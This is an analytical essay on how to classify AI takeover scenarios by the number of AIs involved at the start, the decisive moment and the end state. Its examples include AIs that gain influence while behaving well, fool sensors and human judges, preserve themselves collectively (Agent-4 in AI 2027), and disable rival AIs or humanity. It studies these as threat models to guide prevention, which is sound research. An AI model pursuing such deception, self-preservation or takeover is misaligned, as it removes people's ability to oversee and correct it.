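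*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process, in which people cede authority through many small decisions that each seem sensible because they save time or money. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills they would need to take over. In the "accumulative" scenario of *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), smaller harms weaken society for years until a triggering event causes a catastrophe. The trigger has a date, but calling it the decisive moment would be misleading, because a healthier society would have survived the same event.

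In stories of gradual loss of control, a coder can identify the configuration much more easily than the moment when humans passed the point of no return. The configuration is population-level, and Chin's two-value scheme classifies these stories as "multi-agent".

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that such futures would unfold so smoothly. He objects that in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, every feedback makes matters worse and societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the path might branch, reverse or jump. His evidence is mostly historical analogy, offered as illustration rather than prediction, so it doesn't show how likely a successful backlash is. His argument still gives coders two reasons for caution. A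 long decline in human influence may reverse, so it is not yet a point of no return. A conflict over AI could also supply the turning point that the gradual story lacks, perhaps with far fewer agents involved by then.

The most useful of the three ways to code such a scenario is to use an interval. Suppose AIs gradually come to run the world's payments, transport and food supply. In 2038, governments switch them off for a month as an exercise, and people cope. In 2046, governments try again but give up when deliveries stop within days. Humans lost the ability to reverse course sometime between those years, so the coder compares the configuration at both ends of the interval. If thousands of AIs of similar influence were running things in both years, the label is population-level, however wide the interval is. If three large systems had absorbed most of the others by 2046, the coder should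 record population-level followed by multipolar.

Another option is to mark the moment as absent. That is right for a scenario in which people lose influence but could recover it throughout, since nothing irreversible has happened. A moment that is merely hard to find should not be marked this way. If people could still reverse course in one year and could not in a later one, they lost the ability at some time between the two, even if no single day stands out. Marking such moments as absent would also drop gradual scenarios from an analysis of decisive moments, and those may be the ones that give defenders the most time to act. A third mark, "unknown", should cover stories that don't give enough detail to tell whether or when the moment occurs.

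The remaining option is to date the moment to when humans lose the ability to reverse course, whoever appears to be in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence at a given time from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), and uses a separate score that falls as the estimated probability of permanent loss rises. A low value on either score does not establish an irreversible endpoint unless one can also show that the loss is permanent and that no realistic means of restoring influence remains. By this standard, the failed shutdown of 2046 is strong evidence but not proof, because a slower withdrawal with years of retraining might have worked. The standard also keeps coders from counting ordinary delegation as catastrophe. For example, people who hand decisions to a central bank have not lost control of monetary policy while they can still change the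 bank's mandate.

A label can combine these options. It marks the moment when reversibility is lost, gives that moment as an interval to show how precisely it can be dated, and is "absent" if reversibility is never lost.

### Turning points that only hindsight reveals

Even a sharp turning point may go unnoticed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decline too subtly for anyone to notice before authority is lost, and suggests that methods like those used to forecast time series might detect the decline earlier. This matters little when coding a finished story, because the author knows what happens next. But someone monitoring the real world needs a label they can apply before the outcome is known. Carlsmith's vulnerability conditions suit this purpose better because they begin while people can still act. An analyst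 can ask today whether a failure of safeguards would carry a serious risk of irrecoverable loss, without knowing whether the failure will occur.

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues for the earliest date. He says people planning careers in AI safety should date the takeover from the day they can no longer significantly reduce the risk, which may come years before any AI holds political power. In one example, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and other developers will soon build and release their own. In another, AI is already so profitable that politicians will not slow it down. In a third, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the danger seriously.

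The first example causes a problem for a polarity label. On the day Kokotajlo would pick, the only superhuman AI is in a box and humans still make all the decisions. A coder applying the counting rule on that date would record no AI centres, even if five AIs from five companies disempowered everyone some months later.

The two dates differ because they refer to different people's abilities. Kokotajlo's date marks when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer persuade anyone. The companies could still refuse to release their systems, so humans as a whole have not yet lost the ability to prevent the catastrophe. A point of no return depends on who is acting and with what means. A coder comparing scenarios should base the date on what humans collectively could still do with the means the story gives them. Kokotajlo's earlier date is better for deciding how to spend one's own next five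 years. He adds that influence may be lost over several years, and that the loss may already have begun, so his date can be an interval too.

### A coalition that wins and then breaks up

Suppose four AIs from different developers agree to disable the world's armies and divide the territory equally. None of them could do it alone. They succeed, and six years later one attacks its neighbour. After a long war, two are left.

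The four AIs acted as one, but the coalition test counts them as separate agents because each had its own goal and could have left. The decisive moment is therefore multipolar, and so is the end state if the two survivors reach a lasting balance. Although the label stays the same, the effective number of agents falls from four to two, assuming equal shares at each moment. A coder who treated the coalition as one agent would instead record a takeover by a single system that later split.

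Carlsmith's account of why AIs cooperate helps to separate these cases. AIs may work together because they want the same thing, or because they have made a deal that serves each one's separate aims. If the four make a deal to divide the gains equally, each gets a quarter of what a sole winner would have, so each has something to gain from betraying the others once humans are no longer a common obstacle. Before the takeover, human defenders could exploit the same weakness by offering one member better terms than its allies do. Whether the four shared a goal is therefore worth recording along with the decisive moment, since two takeovers that look identical from outside may unfold differently afterward.

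### The end state

If the final arrangement of power lasts, nearly all of the future takes place under it, so who holds power in it matters more than how they got there. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that it is implausible that several groups would gain a decisive strategic advantage one after another without any of them using it to secure lasting influence. If that is right, the first group to gain such an advantage usually determines the end state, and a coder who labels the takeover has usually labelled the outcome as well.

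One of the post's own stories is an exception. A nation gains a decisive strategic advantage, then surrenders its power by using that advantage to give all humans a roughly equal say in the future. The post classifies this outcome as multipolar. That is reasonable for judging the long-run future, but it hides the period when everyone else depended on the goodwill of one government.

It is also hard to know when a state is final. *pause at least after unipolarity*, a 2026 forum post, points out that the United States had military unipolarity in 2000 and that the world is much less unipolar 26 years later. The post still predicts a more durable version, in which an AI, a victorious country or a coalition holds something close to a worldwide monopoly on violence. That prediction depends on what future technology would allow the winner to do, since the historical record gives little support for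 permanence. The EA Forum entry on singletons defines the "singleton hypothesis" as the claim that intelligent life from Earth will "eventually" form a singleton. Because the claim has no deadline, centuries of divided power would not refute it, and it is of little help in deciding whether a particular scenario has reached its end state.

Analysts can deal with this by fixing a horizon. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* defines a multipolar outcome as one in which no nation has a decisive strategic advantage until at least the end of the 21st century. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), a question on a public forecasting site, is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2050. Its 59 forecasters together put the chance of a singleton at 33%. If one power gained a decisive strategic advantage in 2070 after decades of rivalry, the Metaculus question would presumably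 have resolved as multipolar long before, but the outcome would not be multipolar under the first definition. The two results would seem to conflict only if they were compared without their dates.

A horizon makes the label usable, but the label still isn't enough to judge how good a future is. Bostrom remarked that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within it, so a single centre of power need not mean a uniform world. He also noted that trying to create a singleton by force would carry its own risks in a world where others have significant power. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the goal is a society that can steer itself towards a very good future without yet knowing its destination. On that view, we should evaluate a condition well before any end state, mainly by whether people can still change course. This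 seems right for policy, since nobody can now specify the best final arrangement. Scenarios in which humans have already lost still need the end-state label, because humans are no longer steering.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* does not subdivide those scenarios. In a footnote, it accepts that AIs might settle into one centre of power or several after humanity loses power, and it counts both as existential catastrophe. That is enough for estimating only the probability of human defeat, but too coarse for studying what happens to surviving humans among rival AIs or whether the AIs go on fighting.

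### Matching the moment to the purpose

The best moment to label depends on the purpose, so a coder should start from the decision that the label will inform. A forecast needs a question that someone can settle, so its outcome should be the state on a named date, even if that state is not final. The starting configuration serves as evidence for the forecast. The fallbacks in the table are for scenarios in which the preferred moment is missing or unclear.

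| Purpose | Moment to label | Question for the coder | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Start | Who could still be regulated, or sign an agreement? | The last date when several comparable parties remained |
| Defence | Decisive moment | How many AIs must defenders stop, and are they working together? | An interval, with the configuration at each end |
| Forecasting | End state, as it stands on a fixed date | Which configuration will hold on that date? | A question about whether one AI takes over before that date |
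| Judging the value of the future | End state | Who holds power for good, and with what goals? | The latest state described, with a note on whether it can still change |

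## Recording the whole sequence, and what a single label hides

A coder who labels only the moment that suits one purpose has to reread the scenario when someone needs a label for another purpose. Recording all three moments on the first reading takes a little longer but keeps the order of events. The record has five entries: (1) the configuration at the start, (2) what changed it, (3) the configuration at the decisive moment, (4) what changed it next, and (5) the configuration at the end. For the invented scenario, the entries are (1) population-level, (2) one system outgrows and disables the rest, (3) single-system, (4) its copies split, and (5) multipolar.

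Humans still hold the power at the start of almost every scenario, so a strict count of AI centres of power would nearly always begin at zero. The first entry should therefore compare the AIs only with each other. The forty thousand agents were population-level in this sense.

Where the author gives no configuration, the entry is "not stated". ("Unknown" is for stories that leave it unclear whether or when humans lose control.) Coders will be tempted to fill such gaps with whatever they find likely. For example, someone who believes that rival AIs always merge in the end will tend to record mergers that the author didn't describe. Coders can guard against this by copying the supporting sentence beside each entry, and writing "not stated" when there is none.

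### Seven takeover stories

Seven stories that AI safety researchers discussed widely between 2014 and 2021 make a good test of a single label, because they are usually sorted with one word, "unipolar" or "multipolar". The oldest is the "brain in a box", familiar from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In it, one AI rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes over before anyone can respond.

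Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) contains two stories. In part 1, AIs learn by trial and error to achieve what people can easily measure. Police systems reduce reported crime by hiding information and suppressing complaints, and companies make profits by manipulating their customers. Attempts to fix this eventually meet resistance from "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". In part 2, training also produces some AIs that want influence for its own sake. These AIs behave well while they are weak. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and people cannot remove the remaining AIs.

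Christiano later wrote *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which developers train AIs to make the world look good to human judges. As the AIs grow more capable, they find it easier to control the cameras and other sensors than to improve the world, and they eventually kill or disempower anyone who might interfere.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes two more scenarios. In "Production Web", companies replace their managers and engineers with AI to avoid falling behind competitors that do. The automated companies trade mainly with each other and gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. "Flash economy" is a faster version. A digital currency company releases free bargaining software, which developers use to build "decentralised autonomous organisations" (DAOs), programs that make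 deals on their own account. There are five DAOs on day 30 and dozens by day 60. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. One is growing faster than the other two, but the three agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid a conflict.

The last story is a reply to people who expect AI progress to be too gradual for anyone to get far ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagines several leading AI companies that stop sharing their discoveries. The leader stays about six months ahead, and by then progress is so fast that this lead is enough for it to take over the world, "if it chooses to".

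| Story | Usual label | Start | Decisive moment | End | What changes the configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Unipolar | Single-system | Single-system | Single-system | Nothing |
| Soft takeoff | Unipolar | Multipolar | Single-system | Not stated | One project's lead grows until its rivals no longer matter |
| Flash economy | Multipolar | Population-level | Multipolar | Multipolar | Three DAOs outgrow the rest, then divide the territory |
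| What failure looks like, part 1 | Multipolar | Population-level | Population-level (interval) | Population-level | Nothing |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Multipolar | Population-level | Population-level | Not stated | No change stated |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Multipolar | Population-level | Population-level | Not stated | No change stated |
| Production Web | Multipolar | Population-level | Population-level | Not stated | No change stated |

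Two of the seven stories, soft takeoff and Flash economy, change configuration. Four of the seven have no stated end. Only the brain in a box and part 1 of *What failure looks like* keep the same configuration from start to finish as originally written. The seven stories have five different records, which the usual labels reduce to two.

Christiano and Critch wanted to explain how people could lose control, so their stories did not need to continue after people were dead or powerless. But three of the five multipolar stories do not describe the long-run distribution of power, so they are not evidence about it.

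A reader of *What failure looks like* proposed one way the number of AIs might fall. The reader argued that AIs can merge more easily than human firms can, so some countries might let AI-run companies combine until one AI controls the whole economy, gains a decisive advantage and turns on humanity. Christiano replied that such mergers would add to the risks he described but leave the broad outline the same. He is right about the outline, which concerns the loss of human control, but the record would end with a different number of AIs.

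Some entries in the table took judgement. In part 1, Christiano writes that there may be no discrete point where "consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". A point of no return can exist without anyone agreeing that it has passed, so the entry is an interval instead of "absent". He also says that by the time people spread through the stars, human values will be "just one of many forces". That suggests a population-level ending, although forces are not quite the same as agents.

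In Flash economy, the entry for the decisive moment depends on its date. Early in the second year, a DAO brokers a deal in which every nuclear-armed country gives up its weapons, and armed drones visit some of the leaders to pressure them. If humans lose the ability to resist at that point, many DAOs are still involved and the entry should be population-level. If they lose it once the three largest DAOs have built and fortified their factories, the entry is multipolar. The configuration changes in either case. The end entry is also uncertain, because the three have agreed on borders but, according to Critch, fortify themselves in case of "a future war", which is weaker than a settled peace.

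The soft takeoff scenario varies most between tellings. People often retell it with many AIs spread across the economy at the start and one AI defeating all opposition at the end, which would alter two of its three configurations. In the original, Kokotajlo counts projects, treats a coalition as "just another project", and leaves the ending open. He suggests that a project that had aligned its AI might decline to take over and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. A coder should therefore work from the original wherever possible and note which version the record describes.

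### Chin's taxonomy and its countermeasures

A wrong or outdated label does the most harm when people use it to choose safety measures. This is easy to examine in Chin's taxonomy, which attaches measures to most of its codes. Besides polarity, its codes cover whether the harm is deliberate (intent), whether the AI causes it by succeeding or by failing (competency), and whether humans, AI or both are responsible (entity). They also cover whether the causes form a simple chain or involve feedback and cascades (linearity), whether the harm reaches outsiders (reach), and whether it is a direct or knock-on effect (order).

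Chin codes three of the six risks as "single-agent": cyber offence, sudden loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Gradual loss of control is "multi-agent", and environmental and geopolitical risk are "variable". Only "multi-agent" has measures of its own, so all the measures for a single-agent risk come from the other dimensions.

Suppose a scenario begins as gradual loss of control and ends as a sudden one. Over several years, thousands of AIs take over ordinary work, and then one of them uses the access it has gained to seize power. The table compares the results under each code.

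| Code for the whole scenario | Measures it keeps | Measures it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of control: single-agent, linear, AI | Evaluations of dangerous capabilities; non-agentic AI; visibility into AI agents; governance frameworks for agents | Mapping interactions; infrastructure for agents; threat models for multi-agent systems; hazard analysis for complex systems; policies aimed at structural causes |
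| Gradual loss of control: multi-agent, non-linear, entity variable | Mapping interactions; infrastructure for agents; threat models for multi-agent systems; hazard analysis for complex systems; policies aimed at structural causes | Non-agentic AI; visibility into AI agents; governance frameworks for agents |

Each code omits measures that matter in the other phase. Visibility into individual agents is most useful before the takeover, while the future winner is still one worker among thousands, but the code that fits those years omits it. A single code also gives an incomplete picture of where to intervene. Chin places measures against sudden loss of control mainly upstream, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Measures against gradual loss of control are mostly downstream, such as managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can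 still meet their basic needs. A planner with only one of these labels might monitor the laboratories and ignore the economy, or the reverse.

Multi-agent measures have also become more elaborate since Chin wrote. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has separate sections on failures in how agents interact and failures in the practices that govern them, and it includes controls for the governance failures. Someone who has coded a scenario as "single-agent" has little reason to consult it.

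Chin's pathway for sudden loss of control is based on *AI 2027*, which itself has several competitors. In the story's August 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, holds 20% of the world's computing power and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, holds 10%. The White House has a contingency plan to seize other companies' data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%. With the example threshold of a fifth of world computing power, OpenBrain's AIs only just qualify as a potential centre and DeepCent's do not. The threshold therefore excludes DeepCent, even though OpenBrain's later AI makes a deal with it. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds this cooperation implausible because one side is so much stronger than the other.

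"Single-agent" is a better description of OpenBrain's AI. By September, about 300,000 copies of its Agent-4 model run at once, and OpenBrain's staff use the name for all of them together. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, which happens constantly in ordinary research, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence. That fits the earlier test for counting a group as one agent. The "single-agent" code leaves out the other parties in the story, including an older model, Agent-3, whose job is to check Agent-4 for misalignment. Measures that improve such checking belong under "multi-agent".

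The easiest fix is to record polarity at each step of the pathways already in Chin's method, so that the measures can change along with the scenario. Each pathway runs from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is its creation of bioweapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. The record might show several rival projects at the hazard, one AI or a pair of cooperating AIs at the event, and "not stated" after the consequence. Chin already recognises that real risks can overlap, and gives the example of an AI race that produces an authoritarian regime, which then launches an AI-enabled cyberattack.

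Chin's review of earlier work includes several schemes that record the timing of risks. Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy separates dangers that arise before deployment from those that arise after it. Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) record the stage at which a risk emerges, and the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) covers how fast a risk develops and how hard it is to reverse. Timing alone would not reveal a change in the number of agents, since takeovers by one AI and by fifty can both happen after deployment. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger come closest to a polarity path, classifying global catastrophes by the level of the AI (narrow, young or mature) and by who acts, with "many agents" as one of the options. Their grid gives each catastrophe one place, but a coder could mark a scenario's position at each AI level and join the marks.

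### Chances to intervene

The stories in the table also include periods when people could still have stopped the catastrophe, and how they could have done so depends partly on the number of AIs at the time. On day 30 of Flash economy, a regulator who wanted to shut down every DAO would have had to find five. By day 60 there were dozens, and by day 150 they had arrangements with almost every major company, whose owners would presumably have objected to a shutdown. "Multipolar" is a fair label for the story, but it doesn't show that there were once only five DAOs to shut down.

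In part 2 of *What failure looks like*, the danger grows for years while influence-seeking AIs make themselves useful. Society could still recover from a wave of failures during that time, but Christiano thinks people might not act without a clear warning. If people are good at preventing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one to learn from. The configuration doesn't change when the chance to recover disappears, so a record of configuration changes alone would miss that loss. Each entry should therefore have a date or interval beside it if the author provides one.

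Some offers to AIs work only in particular configurations. In an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses an amnesty in which companies or governments would reward misaligned AIs that turned themselves in. An AI able to take over the world alone would have no use for a reward. But in a world with many AIs, most early ones could expect only to serve humans under close supervision, and later ones to join a faction and bargain for a share, so an amnesty might suit them better. A planner who relied on a label fixed at the moment of takeover could conclude that an amnesty was hopeless, even though it had been reasonable two years earlier. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo's biggest worry was whether humans would keep their side of the bargain.

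Alexander also describes how factions might form. If only three to ten companies can train the largest models, and every copy of a model takes its deepest values from the same training run, all the copies of one company's model could act as a single faction. Millions of AIs would amount to fewer than a dozen centres of power, though no AI had been added or destroyed. If companies instead gave each copy different values through further training, there would be more and smaller factions, and humans might have more room to bargain. In this scenario, the shift from millions of AIs to a few factions could happen without a particular day on which the AIs "go rogue", because people hand over control gradually.

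### Different endings and borrowed probabilities

Two scenarios with the same opening can end very differently. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* describes five core scenarios, partly defined by whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI, and gives each two endings. Sorting the ten endings by the opening arrangement of actors would put both endings of each scenario in the same class.

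An ending can also be hard to classify. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a newer story in the world of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy describes a superintelligence, Consensus-1, that rules the Earth and enforces a treaty between the surviving AIs. One AI may use at most 25% of the resources in space and another at most 50%, and the rest is shared out through human institutions. By that account, a coder who counts those able to use force would enter "single-system". A coder who counts owners of resources would get shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and an effective number of 2.7, which is multipolar. The record should state which kind of power the end entry refers to.

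People who attach a probability to a category also tend to forget which moment the category described. In 2021, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett reported a survey that asked researchers in AI safety and governance how likely various scenarios were, assuming AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The average answers were 16% for a "superintelligence" scenario like the brain in a box, 18% for part 1 of *What failure looks like* and 16% for part 2. War and misuse together received 26%, and everything else 25%. (The combined figure for the three takeover scenarios is 49% rather than 50% because the researchers averaged whole distributions.) These answers are several years old, and they are useful here only to show how the arithmetic can go wrong.

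With the usual labels, 16% of the total is unipolar and 34% is multipolar, but this doesn't show that the experts thought a lasting multipolar world twice as likely as a unipolar one, because part 2 has no stated end. If in half of those cases the surviving AIs fought or merged until one remained, eight percentage points would move from multipolar to unipolar, and the end states would be 24% single-system and 26% with several or many AIs. The survey has no data on whether half is a sensible guess, so a forecaster who wants the odds of an end state has to ask about it directly.

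### Testing whether two coders agree

A detailed record is of little use if two careful readers would fill it in differently for the same scenario. Even a single coder can easily be inconsistent, as Chin's taxonomy shows. Its description of gradual loss of control gives "variable" for competency and order, while its summary table for all six risks gives "competent" and "first-order". The listed measures for the risk include evaluations of dangerous capabilities under the table's codes but not under the description's. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and reports no test of agreement between coders.

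The usual test starts with two people who code the same scenarios separately, using the same written rule. Simply counting the matches flatters them, because some matches would occur even if both were guessing. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of scenarios on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

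Suppose two coders label 20 scenarios as unipolar or multipolar. The first labels 10 unipolar and 10 multipolar, and the second labels 11 unipolar and 9 multipolar. They agree on 8 unipolar and 7 multipolar scenarios, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 15/20, or 0.75. By chance, they would both choose "unipolar" 0.5 × 0.55 of the time and both choose "multipolar" 0.5 × 0.45 of the time, for a total of 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.5, which means the coders achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

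A common convention describes values from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", but the boundaries are arbitrary, and 20 scenarios are too few for a precise figure. The approximate standard error in this example is 0.19, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. Four times as many scenarios would halve the interval's width.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every scenario has the same code, which is likely for the start entry. Suppose two coders label 20 scenarios. They agree on "population-level" for 17 and "multipolar" for one, and disagree about the other two, with each coder choosing "multipolar" once. They match on 90% of the scenarios, but each uses "population-level" 90% of the time, so they would match on 82% by chance, and kappa is only 0.44. The coders should publish the raw agreement beside kappa, and calculate both separately for the start, the decisive moment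 and the end. A low figure for one entry points to the part of the rule that needs work.

The same calculation can compare a plain label with a full record. Suppose the coders now use the five different records that the seven takeover stories produced, and each coder uses each record for a fifth of the 20 scenarios. Chance agreement falls to 5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.2. If the coders assign the same full record to 12 scenarios, pₒ is 0.6 and kappa is again 0.5, so they match less often than they did with two labels but agree equally well after correcting for chance. If they match on only 9, kappa falls to 0.31, and the extra detail has made the coding less reliable.

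Requiring complete records to match is strict, since two coders who agree on the start and the decisive moment but differ on the end get no credit. A weighted version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses. It could count a disagreement between "multipolar" and "population-level" as less serious than one between "single-system" and "population-level", provided that the coders choose the weights before they see the results.

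### When to keep the plain label

If the coders still disagree after improving the rule, the plain label may be the better choice. A rough label applied consistently across two hundred scenarios supports comparisons that a detailed but unreliable label does not. The coders can also choose entry by entry. If they agree about the decisive moment but not about the end, they can publish the decisive moment and leave out the end.

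Detail is also wasted when it would not change what anyone does. Critch tells the Production Web story three times. Management is automated first in one version and engineering in another, and in the third, banks and regulators adapt to the new economy instead of falling behind immediately. The outcome is always the same, because competitive pressure drives the process whoever carries out each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who still get there if one of them wanders off for a moment or different people lead at different times. A government deciding whether to limit that pressure does not need a record of which companies automated first.

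The same example also shows when a plain label is not enough. Critch thinks that changing the conditions in which agents compete must be complemented by measures aimed at individual agents, such as making sure that each has a strong preference against human extinction. People who design those measures need to know how many agents there are at each point. Before coding, it is therefore worth listing the decisions that the classification will inform and checking whether changing each entry in the record would change any of them. Entries that affect none of the decisions can be left out.

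## Estimating whether several agents will become one

Most takeover scenarios end before power settles, so anyone who needs odds for an end state has to estimate whether rival AIs will remain rivals. *The polarity problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, defines polarity by how many superintelligences will shape the future. Its formal Lag-Attack-Defense model reduces the estimate to a comparison of three durations. The model helps with thinking about the first clash between two AIs, but it leaves out the years that follow.

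The essay still seems to be a draft. Cameron Kirk-Giannini's profile page at the Center for AI Safety lists it without a journal, beside another paper by the same pair that appeared in *AI & Society*. Goldstein's later article in that journal, *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2026), is about a different conflict. There also seems to be no published reply to the draft, so the model has probably had little outside scrutiny.

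### Lag, attack and defence

The model has two AIs, both able to plan and both seeking power. The one that appears first has a reason to disable the other before it becomes a threat, and the other has a reason to prepare for that. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. Takeoff begins when an AI comes into existence and ends once it is free to pursue its own goals and able to plan an attack or a defence. Four durations describe the contest:

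- Takeoff time (TT) is the length of takeoff, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume is the same for both AIs.
- Lag time (LT) is the gap between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and put in place a defence.

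Start the clock when the first AI's takeoff begins. Its earliest attack comes at TT + AT. The second AI begins its own takeoff LT later, so its earliest defence comes at LT + TT + DT. The first AI wins if its attack comes before the defence:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

AT < LT + DT

One agent prevails if its attack time is shorter than the other's lag time plus defence time. Otherwise, both survive. The length of takeoff makes no difference because a longer takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally. The second AI is at a disadvantage because, even if it can prepare a defence as quickly as the first can prepare an attack, the defence comes too late by the length of the lag.

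The cancellation works only if the two takeoffs are equally long. Suppose the lag is 15 days, a defence takes 3 days and an attack takes 30. The defence is ready 12 days early. If the second AI's takeoff lasts 20 days longer, perhaps because its developers take more care to align it with human values, the defence is 8 days late and the first AI wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that this "alignment tax" could exist. They would give each AI its own takeoff time, which would add more quantities to guess.

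Bostrom had argued that the shape of a takeoff matters too. He imagined a year-long takeoff in which one project has a six-month lead. Progress is slow for nine months, until the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and it then reaches strong superintelligence in three months. The leader gets there in month 12, but its rival doesn't enter the fast phase until month 15. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, this capability gap doesn't affect the outcome, because an attack always succeeds unless it meets a defence, which always stops it.

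Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that takeoff would matter again if the odds of victory depended on relative capability. They mention formulas from the economics of conflict. In one, the leader's chance of winning is C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ), where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and its rival use in the fight, and m sets how much an advantage counts. A leader that uses twice as much computing power as its rival wins two times in three if m is 1, and eight times in nine if m is 3. The shape of takeoff would then affect the ratio of C₁ to C₂ when the fight starts.

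### From durations to probabilities

Nobody knows the three durations, so a forecaster has to work with probabilities. The simpler of the draft's two methods requires only a view on how the durations rank by length. In four of the six possible orderings, the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time, so their sum is longer too and the first AI wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects a lag of months, an attack time of days and a defence time about half as long as the attack time.

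| Ordering, longest first | Outcome | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | One AI | 0.70 |
| Lag, defence, attack | One AI | 0.20 |
| Defence, attack, lag | One AI | 0.01 |
| Defence, lag, attack | One AI | 0.01 |
| Attack, lag, defence | Either | 0.04 |
| Attack, defence, lag | Either | 0.04 |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound. The last two rows can have either outcome. With an attack time of 10 days, a lag of 6 and a defence time of 5, the lag and defence time add up to 11 days, which is longer than the attack, so the first AI wins. With a defence time of 3 days, both would survive.

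The other method gives each duration a bell curve. With an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the probability of a single winner is almost exactly 1. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, it is about 0.003. In the second case, lag plus defence time is on average 12 less than attack time. The standard deviations are 3 for the lag, 3 for the attack and 1 for the defence, so the standard deviation of the difference is 4.4 (the square root of 9 + 9 + 1). The first AI therefore wins only if the difference is at least about 2.75 standard deviations above its average.

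This small figure comes more from the narrow curves than from any knowledge of the future. If the lag's standard deviation is 7 instead of 3, the probability rises twentyfold to 0.06. If the average lag is 27 instead of 15, the probability is exactly one half. A forecaster who is unsure of the lag by a couple of weeks can't justify reporting the probability to three decimal places.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that defence takes longer than attack, partly because of an argument from cybersecurity. Suppose an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software. They will probably find different flaws, in which case the attack succeeds. The advantage shrinks as both sides search harder, because a defender that finds nearly every flaw can repair what it finds. AIs capable of takeover would presumably search very thoroughly, so the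 argument seems weakest for them. The lag is also hard to estimate. More projects would tend to shorten it, while sudden jumps in capability would lengthen it.

One of the draft's proposals for preserving several AIs is to limit their resources. Suppose the first AI's attack takes 100 days, and the second AI starts a 50-day defence 51 days after the attack begins. The attack finishes on day 100, one day before the defence is ready. If scarcer resources make both take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence 75, but the lag is still 51 days. The defence is then ready on day 126, before the attack finishes, and both AIs survive.

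The result in this example depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Slowing attack and defence by the same factor helps the second AI only if attack takes longer than defence. Here a slowdown of just over 2% would have been enough, because the lag is almost exactly at the tipping point. With a lag of 80 days, the 50% slowdown would fail. It would also fail if the shortage delayed the second project too and stretched the lag by half, to 76.5 days, because the defence would then not be ready until day 151.5. A limit on resources therefore works best if it takes effect after both takeoffs have begun.

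### When the agents can choose

In the basic model, the first AI always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it compare the expected value of attacking with that of pursuing its other goals. If p is its estimate of the chance of success, it attacks when

p > (value of not attacking − value of failing) / (value of winning − value of failing)

Suppose an AI values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 40 and a failed attack at 30. It will attack if it thinks its chance of victory is above 14%. If a failed attack would bring retaliation and the loss of valuable trade, lowering its value to −50, the threshold rises to 60%, and an AI with an even chance of victory would no longer attack. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker, and giving AIs goals that a complete victory would advance only slightly, such as goals that concern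 only the near future. They expect the rival to defend itself almost regardless, because being caught without a defence is much worse than wasting some effort.

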